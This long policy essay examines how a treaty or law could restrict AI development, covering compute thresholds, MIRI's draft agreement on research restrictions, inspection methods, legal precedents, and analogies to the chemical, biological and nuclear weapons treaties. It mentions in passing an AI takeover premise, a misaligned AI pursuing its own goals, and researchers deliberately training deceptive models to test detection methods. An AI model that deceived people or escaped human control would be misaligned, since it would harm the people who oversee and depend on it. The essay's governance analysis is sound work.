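Developers can already train more capable models than before with the same amount of compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was released five years later, took about the same amount of compute to train, and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Comparisons like this imply that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction would take between four and ten years.

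A saving that large remains an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that they had no compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones, even with every modern improvement. If the largest gains appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the last tenfold reduction may be much harder than the first. The small, efficient model is still plausible within the lifetime of a treaty, but nobody can be sure it will arrive by a particular year.

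A drafter could try to allow for this by starting with a lower limit. A fixed limit would have to be about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP to keep an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today out of reach for ten years, if efficiency improved threefold a year. At Ho's best guess of tenfold, it would have to be 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in less than half a minute.

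## Restricting research on algorithms

No government could keep lowering a compute limit at that rate, because the limit would soon apply to ordinary computers. MIRI's agreement therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues argue that AI becomes more capable through both more computation and better methods, so a law that limits only one leaves developers free to improve the other. A method that cuts the compute needed for training tenfold has the same effect as raising the limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP.

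They worry most about another sudden advance on the scale of the transformer, because steady gains would at least give officials time to respond. They also expect that large gains remain to be found, because people learn from far less data than today's models need.

### What the drafts restrict

The proposed restrictions have become narrower since they first appeared. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict any improvement in the methods used to create leading models that would make them more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It would also restrict all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The literal wording includes a university project on logical reasoning software with no prospect of becoming dangerous.

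Article VIII of the November 2025 agreement covers only research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification. It covers a better way of training general-purpose AI only if the method would "significantly increase" capabilities towards that level or "dramatically reduce" the computational resources needed. Both versions also restrict methods for spreading training across many sites, which could evade inspection, and work on better AI chips. A data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

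In their commentary on Article VIII, however, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, which is much broader than the article itself. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments could keep the option of halting AI development, bases its plan on MIRI's agreement. Its description of the restricted research also sets no minimum size of improvement.

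The restrictions may not cover scaffolds. The earlier draft excludes methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting, and the agreement's list of examples refers to training methods. The list isn't exhaustive, so the general wording of Article VIII might still cover a scaffold that organised thousands of AI agents much better, but a researcher could reasonably conclude that it doesn't.

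The agreement permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate models and robots built for particular tasks, as long as the research doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. The earlier draft allowed exceptions to its training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medicine, but its article on research had no exemption for applications. Neither version of that article exempts safety research.

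A Research Controls division, staffed by representatives of the member countries, would class restricted research as either controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to review. They would have to prevent banned research, including funding, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues made the list of prohibited activities long so that no government could disclaim responsibility if, for example, a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Researchers could ask the division where the boundaries were, and would need to, because Article VIII doesn't specify which restricted research would be controlled and which would be banned.

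### Applying the restrictions

The table applies both versions to the efficiency paper and five other invented examples.

| Example | Earlier draft | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Code that makes chips train models 30% faster | Restricted | Probably unrestricted |
| An optimiser that halves the compute needed | Restricted | Unclear |
| A safety finding that also makes training cheaper | Restricted | Depends on the saving |
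| A self-driving model | Probably unrestricted | Permitted |
| A mathematical proof about how networks learn | Depends on its use | Unclear until someone uses it |
| The efficiency paper | Restricted | Restricted |

The faster code in the first row is an attention kernel, which runs a transformer's central calculation on a chip. Faster kernels usually get the same results by moving less data, so they barely change the number of operations, and a limit on FLOP doesn't affect them. But they do help people with unmonitored chips get results sooner. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s working 30% faster could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a year and a half instead of two years. The agreement restricts dramatic savings in "computational resources", which could mean operations or chip time, and a kernel mainly saves chip time.

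A ban that covers only dramatic savings in training compute could miss nearly all the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, because most of them saved less than half. Even halving the compute may not count as dramatic, but seven improvements of that size would together reduce it 128-fold. A limit on the cumulative saving would solve this, but the seventh researcher would then break the law because of the other six researchers' work.

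Suppose a team doing interpretability research, the study of what a model's internal numbers do, is looking for signs of dangerous goals. It discovers that a third of the model's components are useless, and that leaving them out makes training much cheaper. The team couldn't have known this in advance. Article IX of the agreement would require governments to set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, which would keep the finding from spreading but also withhold it from other safety researchers who could use it. Safety and capability research have overlapped before. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began partly as safety research and later helped make ChatGPT a successful product.

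The agreement is meant to protect applications such as self-driving models. Engineers working on such a model could still breach the research restrictions if they invented a better way to train any network on video. A regulator might decide whether the method was restricted by checking whether it worked equally well on text or protein data.

A mathematical proof is harder to judge, because a mathematician could prove, without using any chips, that a certain type of network learns from very little data. Engineers might learn from the result exactly which designs to try, or it might have no practical use for decades.

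Both drafts clearly restrict the efficiency paper. A tenfold saving is dramatic under any interpretation, and the author's aim of saving electricity doesn't matter. If the division classed the method as banned, her government would have to stop her from publishing or teaching it.

### Banning by topic, intent, result or publication

A ban by topic, such as a ban on research into optimisers, is the easiest kind to understand and check compliance with. But it would stop people from improving an optimiser that worked only for small medical models, and it would not cover breakthroughs on topics nobody thought to list.

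If the law depended on intent, it would not punish accidental discoveries. The efficiency paper would be legal, but its method would be just as useful to someone building a dangerous system, and a researcher with worse intentions could claim an innocent motive. The British bill relies partly on intent in its ban on automating AI research.

Banning research by its result targets the danger most directly, and the agreement mostly takes this approach. But researchers often learn the result only by running the experiment that the law was supposed to prevent. Article VIII refers to what research "would" do, so officials have to predict the result. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that researchers register their plans in advance, but acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict.

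A ban on publishing research on algorithms would let the research continue but stop other people from learning about it. This would help keep small, efficient models out of reach of most groups. It would do little to stop a large company that already keeps its best methods secret, and such a company might be the first to build superintelligence.

### How inspectors would find breaches

Inspectors would check the code for any training run above 10^22 FLOP against the agreement's official whitelist of approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. Scher explains that a group might develop a method on a few hidden chips but would then want a large cluster to make full use of it, and nearly all large clusters would be monitored.

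Under the earlier draft's training rules, developers would submit their code and could go ahead if the international agency neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days. A whitelist, which those rules lack, is stricter. It is also safer than a public list of banned methods, because developers in other countries could use such a list to learn which ideas were worth copying.

Its usefulness depends on how specific it is. If it approved "reinforcement learning" in general, many new methods would qualify, but if it approved only one version with fixed settings, engineers might need permission to correct a mistake. The agreement partly addresses this by letting officials approve small changes to a run in advance. Better data would be harder to detect than better code. Scher thinks methods for verifying which data a developer used still need work, and that it may be hard even to define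 an improvement in data. This is a serious weakness if, as Patel and Han found, most recent gains have come from data.

Interviews could uncover research that never reached a monitored cluster. American and Chinese officials would question people who had worked on restricted subjects or were now working on related ones, and the person's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. If a former OpenAI engineer claimed to be writing medical software, interviewers could ask which chips the new company rents and what experiments it has run, then check the answers against rental records and colleagues' accounts. A well-prepared liar might still deceive them. Scher suggests lie detectors as an extra check but notes that scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. The agreement would also let officials track where these researchers worked. The If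 Anyone Builds It draft would have had them track the researchers' whereabouts too.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best sources on secret projects. One precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Officials could also test the models companies use. If models keep improving while training compute stays fixed, someone has probably found a better method.

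### How many researchers there are to monitor

Scher and colleagues reach their estimate of thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers by counting several different groups.

| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to building leading models | Hundreds | The head of an Amazon AI laboratory would trust fewer than 150 with a huge compute budget |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 2,708 contributors credited on six models, increased to allow for other companies |
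| People attending leading AI conferences | 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | 896,000 employees at ten companies |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of the Hugging Face website and students on a popular course |

These figures are rough. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given a few months before the agreement came out, Scher (2025) estimated the technical staff of leading companies at only 1,000 or 2,000. In the 2026 paper, Scher called tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the relevant researchers.

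Whether interviews are practical depends on the size of the group. If one official could interview 400 people a year, interviewing 50,000 people annually would take 125 officials, and interviewing 10 million would take 25,000.

The count is least reliable for the people who invent new methods. Credits on a large model include many engineers who have never invented a method and omit academics who have. Those academics matter because small experiments can produce important advances. Barnett found that eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the innovations he studied. A ban lasting decades would also have to deal with students who haven't been counted yet.

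### Legal precedents

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before governments required it. From 1940, Leo Szilard and others withheld papers that might have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor, according to a history cited in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). German scientists got the same measurement wrong, chose heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. Withholding a single result can evidently slow a rival, at least when few people can reproduce it.

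The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made this secrecy compulsory. It defined "restricted data" as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, or using that material to generate power, except for anything the Atomic Energy Commission decided was safe to publish. The definition covers even ideas that private scientists develop without government information, so these ideas are "born secret". Congress loosened the system in 1954 so that private companies could develop nuclear power. The Act restricted information by topic, and atomic energy was easier to isolate than AI training methods, which thousands of companies use for harmless products.

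In 1979 the US government sued under the Act, and a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the explanation together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

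A government that classified AI research would face the same question. Mark and Scher call such a scheme a classic prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume this is unconstitutional unless the speech poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. Someone who accepts the takeover premise can argue that the harm would be irreparable. It would be much harder to show that a paper about optimisers posed a direct and immediate threat, because other people would first have to use it to build a dangerous system. MIRI presents the analysis, later titled *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025), as a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise.

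The Bernstein litigation tested similar limits on software. In the 1990s American export rules treated encryption programs as military goods, so Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who had written one, needed a licence before he could publish it online. A federal court ruled for him in 1996, holding that source code is speech and that the licensing system was a prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before a new ruling, so the case doesn't bind other courts. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not a model's weights. If so, Congress could restrict the small efficient model more easily than the paper explaining how to train it.

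American policy on gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities, has relied mainly on controlling funding. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for experiments it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily transmitted through the air between mammals. Scher points out that the pause applied only to government money, though people often describe it as a pause on the research itself.

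Officials have since revised the definition three times. In 2017 they replaced the three named viruses with a general category, which covered any pathogen that an experiment had made more transmissible or more virulent and that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. A 2024 policy added experiments that help a pathogen evade existing immunity. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another funding pause. Its definition covers research that could have significant consequences for society and that "seeks or achieves" any of seven outcomes, such as altering the range of species a pathogen infects. That wording includes research that aims for one of these outcomes and research that produces one by accident.

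This policy is a useful model for revising a definition but a poor one for enforcing it against AI companies, because they mostly pay for their own research. The biologists also had an easier task, since they can test whether a modified virus spreads better between ferrets, while nobody can measure how much closer an algorithm brings the field to superintelligence.

### Objections and replies

Even if the restrictions were lawful, they could obstruct the safety research that a halt is supposed to make time for. Safety researchers often train and modify models, and some of what they learn will make models more capable. Scher and colleagues hope that the restrictions will do negligible harm outside AI but accept that they may have to be fairly broad within it. Officials could class most safety work as controlled and allow it to continue under review. Exempting it completely would be risky,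 because a company could avoid the restrictions by renaming its capabilities team a safety team. The 2026 paper deliberately leaves open which research to ban, so the problem of safety research that also improves capabilities remains unsolved.

Secrecy would make mistakes hard to correct. If officials wrongly banned a paper, they might refuse to explain why for fear of revealing the method. Under Article VIII, researchers could ask the division to clarify or change the boundaries, but it gives them no independent appeal. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the inspection methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence built by a private company. They suggest narrow powers, openness and shared control between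 countries as safeguards. These would help much more against deliberate abuse by a government than against honest mistakes by officials judging a paper.

The objection that the knowledge is already public has a better answer, which is that the agreement only has to prevent further improvements. It doesn't try to make published methods such as the transformer secret again, and the whitelist could consist of methods that are already public. Leading companies also have unpublished methods, which Scher thinks may be several months ahead of public knowledge. These would be difficult to protect, because a valuable secret may be small enough for an employee to remember.

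The restrictions might also push research underground. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world. The counterargument is that most people obey the law, investors would withdraw, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so secret researchers would eventually need more chips and be easier to catch. Scher guesses that total effort on this research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold gain in efficiency that takes 4.2 years at the threefold annual rate would take 42 years with 10% of the effort. In practice it would probably take less time, because many researchers now duplicate one another's work.

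This reply is much weaker if AI systems can do the research, as Claude already partly does at Anthropic. Someone with a few hidden chips would then not need staff, who might report the project or reveal it in an interview. Scher suggests preventing developers from training such models, for instance by limiting code to 5% of the training data, and monitoring how people use existing models. Neither measure would affect a capable model that somebody had already downloaded onto unmonitored chips.

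## What chemical and biological weapons treaties offer as models

A law that names compute totals or research methods leaves developers free to work on whatever it does not name. The governments that banned chemical weapons faced the same difficulty. Chemists keep inventing poisons, and many of the old ones have ordinary uses. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this by defining chemical weapons broadly and separately listing particular chemicals for inspectors.

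### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article II treats all toxic chemicals, and the precursors used to make them, as weapons unless their owner intends them for a purpose that the convention allows. The types and quantities must also fit that purpose. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently. A rule like this, which prohibits whatever lacks a permitted purpose, is called a general-purpose criterion.

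The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine. States may also hold toxic chemicals to develop protection against chemical weapons, for military uses that don't depend on poisoning anyone (some rocket fuels are toxic), and for law enforcement, including riot control.

Under the condition about types and quantities, an owner can't justify holding a toxic chemical just by claiming a peaceful purpose. A waterworks can justify holding chlorine to treat water, but not the nerve agent sarin, which has no use in water treatment, or far more chlorine than it could use.

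The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses a similar test. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office, quotes Article I, which bans germs and toxins unless their type and amount can be justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Under this wording, whether the material is banned depends on whether a peaceful purpose could justify it, not on what its owner intends.

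Countries have put the chemical criterion into criminal law, so there is some evidence of how courts handle it. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 carries a maximum sentence of life in prison, as does ControlAI's bill. In 2015 a jury convicted a Liverpool man, Mohammed Ali, of trying to buy the poison ricin online. He said he had only been curious, but was sentenced to eight years in prison.

Federal prosecutors used the American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the door and car of her husband's lover, causing a minor burn on the lover's thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the law did not apply. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that on the government's reading, a parent who thought of killing the children's goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. A criterion this broad relies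 on prosecutors and judges to exclude trivial cases.

### Listing chemicals for inspectors

No inspectorate could visit everyone who owns a toxic chemical, so the Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states must declare above certain quantities. The schedules rank chemicals by how useful they are in weapons and how much peaceful industry needs them. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the full text with its annexes, gives the quantities.

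| Schedule | Example | Peaceful use | When a site must be declared | When inspectors may make routine visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin | Almost none | Above 100 g a year for research or medicine; any amount for work on protection | At every declared site |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Above 1 tonne a year | Above 10 tonnes |
| 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes |

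Some Schedule 2 chemicals have lower declaration thresholds, such as 1 kg for BZ, which causes delirium. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

The schedules often name a family of related molecules instead of a single one, so that a chemist can't get around them by changing a few atoms. Factories that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals also have to register, because their equipment is versatile enough to make other chemicals (UK Government, 2016). Inspectors mainly check that these factories aren't making Schedule 1 chemicals.

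Chemical weapons inspectors visit only a sample of Schedule 3 sites and factories making unlisted chemicals. The yearly limit for each country is three inspections plus 5% of its declared sites of these kinds, up to 20. A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 can receive at most 20, which covers 2% of them.

Only Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines what counts as a chemical weapon. Inspectors use the convention's schedules, which list particular chemicals, to decide where to look. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that these schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A company can therefore legally own hundreds of tonnes of a listed chemical, and someone who uses an unlisted chemical as a weapon still breaks the convention.

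### The Novichok agents

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to have them listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Doing so could have exposed intelligence sources and revealed a new class of poison to other countries.

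The schedules therefore did not list Novichoks in March 2018, when attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent living in Salisbury. The same kind of poison, from a discarded perfume bottle, later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. Russia denies involvement. Whoever was responsible, the attack still broke the convention, because poisoning people is not a permitted purpose. Chemistry World makes the same point about chlorine, another unlisted chemical, which attackers used in Syria.

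Member states added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in November 2019, partly through OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Once the change took effect the following June, states had to declare facilities that made them, and inspectors could visit. The delay weakened the listing, because a state did not have to declare a facility that it had dismantled before the listing took effect. Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish buildings at the institute where, according to former Soviet scientists, work on Novichoks began.

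Costanzi and Koblentz point out that the schedules still omit one family of Novichoks and list only one member of another. A state could develop the unlisted agents without declaring them, though using them as weapons would be just as illegal as using the listed ones.

The criterion was tested again in 2026. In February, five European governments announced that laboratory samples showed Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs. In the *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2026), they blamed Russia, which claims that he died of natural causes. The convention's schedules name only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, but no amendment was needed for the convention to cover epibatidine. The head of the OPCW had confirmed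 by 10 March that it was covered, according to the UK Government's *National Statement of the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2026).

Drafters of an AI ban would like a rule with this property, since they expect new methods to surprise them. The Novichok case also supports the worry about publishing a list of dangerous algorithms. Governments left this known weapon off a treaty's list for 26 years, partly because listing it would have advertised it.

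### A definition without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention relies almost entirely on the broad criterion. It has no schedules, declaration thresholds or inspectorate. States that suspect a breach can consult each other or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, the United States and three other countries have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and foreign governments could not require an inspection. President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

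Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, because a germ-weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory, and that visits would expose commercial secrets and American defences.

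Weeks later, *The New York Times* revealed how far American defensive research had gone. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from parts that anyone could buy, though it made only harmless bacteria. Another Pentagon agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that might defeat the American vaccine. Officials said all three projects were legal because the government needed to understand the threat. Critics replied that Article I separately bans means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", and that a bomblet falls under this ban whatever the reason for building it. Both sides accepted the definition but disagreed about how to classify work that looked the same whether it was meant for attack or defence, and there was no inspector to examine the quantities.

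AI safety research raises the same dispute. Researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people so that they can test ways of detecting deception, which produces a deceptive model even though their purpose is protective.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country make Schedule 1 chemicals for protective purposes, but mainly at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. An AI agreement could similarly let each country build dangerous models for study at one monitored laboratory with a fixed number of chips, though ControlAI's bill has no such provision.

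The biological treaty's failures are only partly due to its lack of inspectors. The chemical treaty has inspectors, yet the five governments that accused Russia over Navalny also suspect that Russia never destroyed all its chemical weapons. Germs are also harder to control than chemicals because a small sample can be grown into a large stock. A finished AI model is similar, since anyone with one copy can make many more. The chips needed to train it are more like a chemical plant, since they are bulky and expensive and can't be copied like software.

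### Nuclear quantities and an undefined explosion

In nuclear inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. People such as Hernandez have these figures in mind when they ask for an equally clear threshold for AI.

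But 8 kg is the size of loss that inspectors must be able to detect, not a legal limit. Japan lawfully owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, over 5,000 times as much, under the agency's supervision. Nor is 8 kg the minimum for a weapon, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons doesn't define "nuclear weapon". Nuclear law therefore resembles chemical law more than it first appears to, because in both a general ban defines the offence and the numbers are used to organise inspections.

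The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 defines even less. It prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" without defining a nuclear explosion. Negotiators feared that states would exploit a definition by testing just outside it. Instead, the main nuclear powers have publicly taken the ban to mean that no test may produce a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. This has mostly worked because physicists broadly agree about what an explosion is, and a worldwide network of sensors can detect all but the smallest. It has worked less well for those smallest explosions. Since 2019 the United States has accused Russia of tests that broke this standard, and the sensors can't show whether it did. The treaty has also never entered into force, because several countries have not ratified it.

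A few governments could leave "superintelligence" undefined in a treaty if they trusted one another's understanding of the term. But experts disagree about AI far more than physicists do about explosions, and no sensor would detect the creation of a superintelligence. An undefined term would also be hard to defend in a law that punishes engineers with prison.

### A general-purpose criterion for AI

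Translated as directly as possible, the chemical model would give something like this:

> Nobody may develop, acquire or keep a general AI system, or the means of making one, except for a permitted purpose. The type and scale of the system or means must fit that purpose. Attached schedules list the chips, training runs and methods that must be declared or inspected, but leaving something off the schedules does not make it legal.

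Miotti says that his draft treaty incorporates principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Like the chemical treaty, it combines numerical limits with a catch-all ban, in this case on any "highly dangerous" AI. But it applies to work "for civilian or military purposes", so it omits the purpose test at the centre of the chemical treaty. *Governing Dual-Use Technologies* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, studies the chemical, biological and nuclear agreements for lessons about AI. Most of the lessons it draws are about institutions: verification, enforcement, the balance of power between members and ways of keeping up with new technology.

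In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that AI is an enabler, like electricity or the combustion engine, rather than a weapon. That is a good reason not to ban AI in general, but a weaker objection to a general-purpose criterion, which exists because substances such as chlorine become weapons only when someone decides to use them that way.

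The more serious problem is that a company's purpose would hardly help a court tell prohibited AI projects from permitted ones. Someone who keeps sarin in a garage probably means to kill people, while a hospital laboratory doesn't. But nearly all AI companies say, and many sincerely believe, that they are building AI to cure diseases and make people richer. Those count as "other peaceful purposes" under the chemical treaty's wording, so a ban on superintelligence that copied it directly would allow the projects it is meant to stop.

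People who accept the takeover premise mostly fear an accident, and the Chemical Weapons Convention was not written to prevent accidents. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Had the convention been in force, the factory's chemicals would still have been legal, because making pesticide is a permitted purpose. Other laws deal with factory safety. If a well-meaning company lost control of its AI, the disaster would be much closer to the Bhopal leak than to a deliberate attack like the Salisbury nerve agent poisoning.

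A misaligned AI would also differ from sarin in having goals of its own. Its makers' purpose would therefore be a poor guide to what it did, whereas an owner's purpose is a fair guide to what will happen to sarin.

ControlAI deals with this by rejecting good intentions as a defence and punishing recklessness as well as intent. This is close to the opposite of a general-purpose criterion, and it is the better design for dealing with accidents.

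### Choosing the permitted purposes

A drafter could still use the treaties' purpose-based criterion by replacing "other peaceful purposes" with a closed list. The list might permit AI for named medical, scientific and industrial tasks, research on controlling AI, defence against attacks that use AI, and continued use of existing models. It would not include building a more capable general system.

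Officials would then rely mainly on the condition about kind and scale, which works well in some cases. Suppose a company says it wants to train a model to read X-rays. An official can ask why it needs 10^26 FLOP when similar tools have needed a tiny fraction of that, and why the training data includes millions of computer programs. The official can check the answers without relying on the company's sincerity, because medical researchers would know how much compute and what data such a model needs, much as chemists know how much chlorine a waterworks uses.

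It helps much less with general products. A company that sells an office assistant can truthfully say that its customers would benefit from a model that was better at everything, so no amount of compute is clearly too much. The drafter could forbid general assistants, which would outlaw much of today's industry, or permit them up to some level of ability. The second option would require the law to define that level, again by comparison with humans, power over governments or a list of skills.

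The chemical criterion avoids this problem because laboratories can test whether a chemical is toxic. The purpose test then only has to separate legal toxic chemicals from illegal ones. AI has no equally clear term for a purpose test to apply to.

### What the schedules could contain

AI chips are the best candidates for controls like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors can count them, few companies can make them, and sellers can record who bought them. They would suit a category like the convention's Schedule 3, which covers chemicals that could be used in weapons but are also widely used in industry.

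Quantity thresholds could also apply to training runs. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the chemical treaty usually sets the inspection threshold at ten times the declaration threshold. By the same ratio, developers might declare runs above 10^21 FLOP and accept inspections above 10^22, where MIRI's agreement starts to require approval. MIRI's ban above 10^24 FLOP is more like the treaty's one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals, but that limit covers a country's total holdings, while MIRI's applies to each run separately.

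A fixed compute limit would permit more capable systems as algorithms improve, whereas a kilogram of sarin is as poisonous now as it was in 1993, when governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in ten years will achieve what would take about 6 × 10^28 FLOP today. Compute schedules would therefore need revising far more often than the chemical ones, which states first changed 22 years after the convention took effect.

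Exemptions for small quantities don't suit AI research methods, because a method has no weight. The AI equivalent of a laboratory exempted under the 100-gram limit could discover a method that every data centre in the world could use the next day. The chemical treaty doesn't try to control such ideas. Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked in the Soviet chemical weapons programme, published the structures of Novichok agents in a book before the treaty's schedules listed them.

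A treaty could list abilities such as hacking on a schedule, but inspectors would find them only by testing a finished model. These abilities also have no natural unit, so a drafter could not set a declaration level at one-tenth of an inspection level.

The 2% sampling rate might not work for AI either. Chemical inspectors can tolerate missing an illegal batch, because one batch can't end the world and they may catch the next. Someone who accepts the premise that a superintelligence could take over would want inspectors to examine every large training run. That would be feasible while there are only dozens a year, but examining millions of small runs would not be.

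### The British precursors compared with the schedules

ControlAI's bill also has three lists, but it sorts entries by type, while the chemical schedules sort them by danger and usefulness.

| Class in the British bill | Required entry | Main rule | Closest chemical schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power | Large suppliers record who uses it, how much and what for | 3 |
| Skills | Hacking and three others | Developers take precautions against improving them | 2, loosely |
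| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Banned | 1, but stricter |

In the bill, resources are the closest equivalent to scheduled chemicals. Under section 4, a resource must be measurable by quantity, capacity or throughput, and ministers must put computing power on the list. Ministers would designate certain suppliers, starting with those that provide a large share of the national total. These suppliers would record each customer's purpose "so far as is known to the provider". Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report any suspicion that a customer was breaking the law. Investigators could therefore use a customer's purpose as a clue, although the bill does not allow it as a defence.

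Skills can't be measured by quantity as chemicals can, and the bill's rule on accelerants is stricter than anything in the chemical schedules. A university may make 99 grams of sarin a year for medical research without declaring it to the OPCW, but the bill makes no similar exception for a small experiment in automated AI research.

The larger difference is that adding a skill to the British list would expand the bill's main offence, which carries a life sentence, whereas putting a chemical on a schedule never makes it a weapon. Mistakes in ControlAI's lists matter much more because the lists define the offence as well as directing officials. An overlong list of skills could send a programmer to prison, while an overlong chemical schedule creates some paperwork for companies.

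### The five test cases

The table applies the draft criterion twice, once with the chemical treaty's open list of purposes and once with the closed list. It assumes schedules that cover large chip clusters and training runs above 10^22 FLOP.

| Case | Open list of purposes | Closed list of purposes | Would inspectors know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large frontier model | Legal | Illegal | Yes |
| The small efficient model | Legal | Illegal | Yes, if the developer declares it |
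| The narrow specialist | Legal | Legal, if its data and compute suit protein design | Yes |
| The research agents | Legal | Illegal if they are improving general AI | Probably, from the chips |
| The efficiency paper | Legal | Unclear | Only after publication |

With the open list, everything is legal as long as the developer means well. The closed list handles narrow specialist models and small, efficient models better than a compute limit alone, which gets both wrong. Under the criterion, the specialist model's compute would trigger an inspection, but the model would be allowed once inspectors found that it was a protein tool. The small model would be illegal for the same reason as the large one, whatever its compute, just as Novichoks were illegal before they were added to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

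The efficiency paper remains hard to classify because its author wants to save electricity, but her method would help a company building superintelligence as much as an X-ray company. The criterion was made for materials that one person holds for one purpose at a time, but each reader of a published idea can use it for a different purpose.

The ban might also be hard to enforce against the small model. Training it now would take 1,000 chips for two weeks, which inspectors have a fair chance of noticing. If later methods let someone train an equally capable model on a few chips in an office, the ban would still apply, but enforcing it would depend on informants and luck, as it does for a germ laboratory under the Biological Weapons Convention.

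## Who may redraw the line

A general-purpose criterion needs little updating because it doesn't list specific items. Most of the other definitions go out of date, so someone must have the power to change them.
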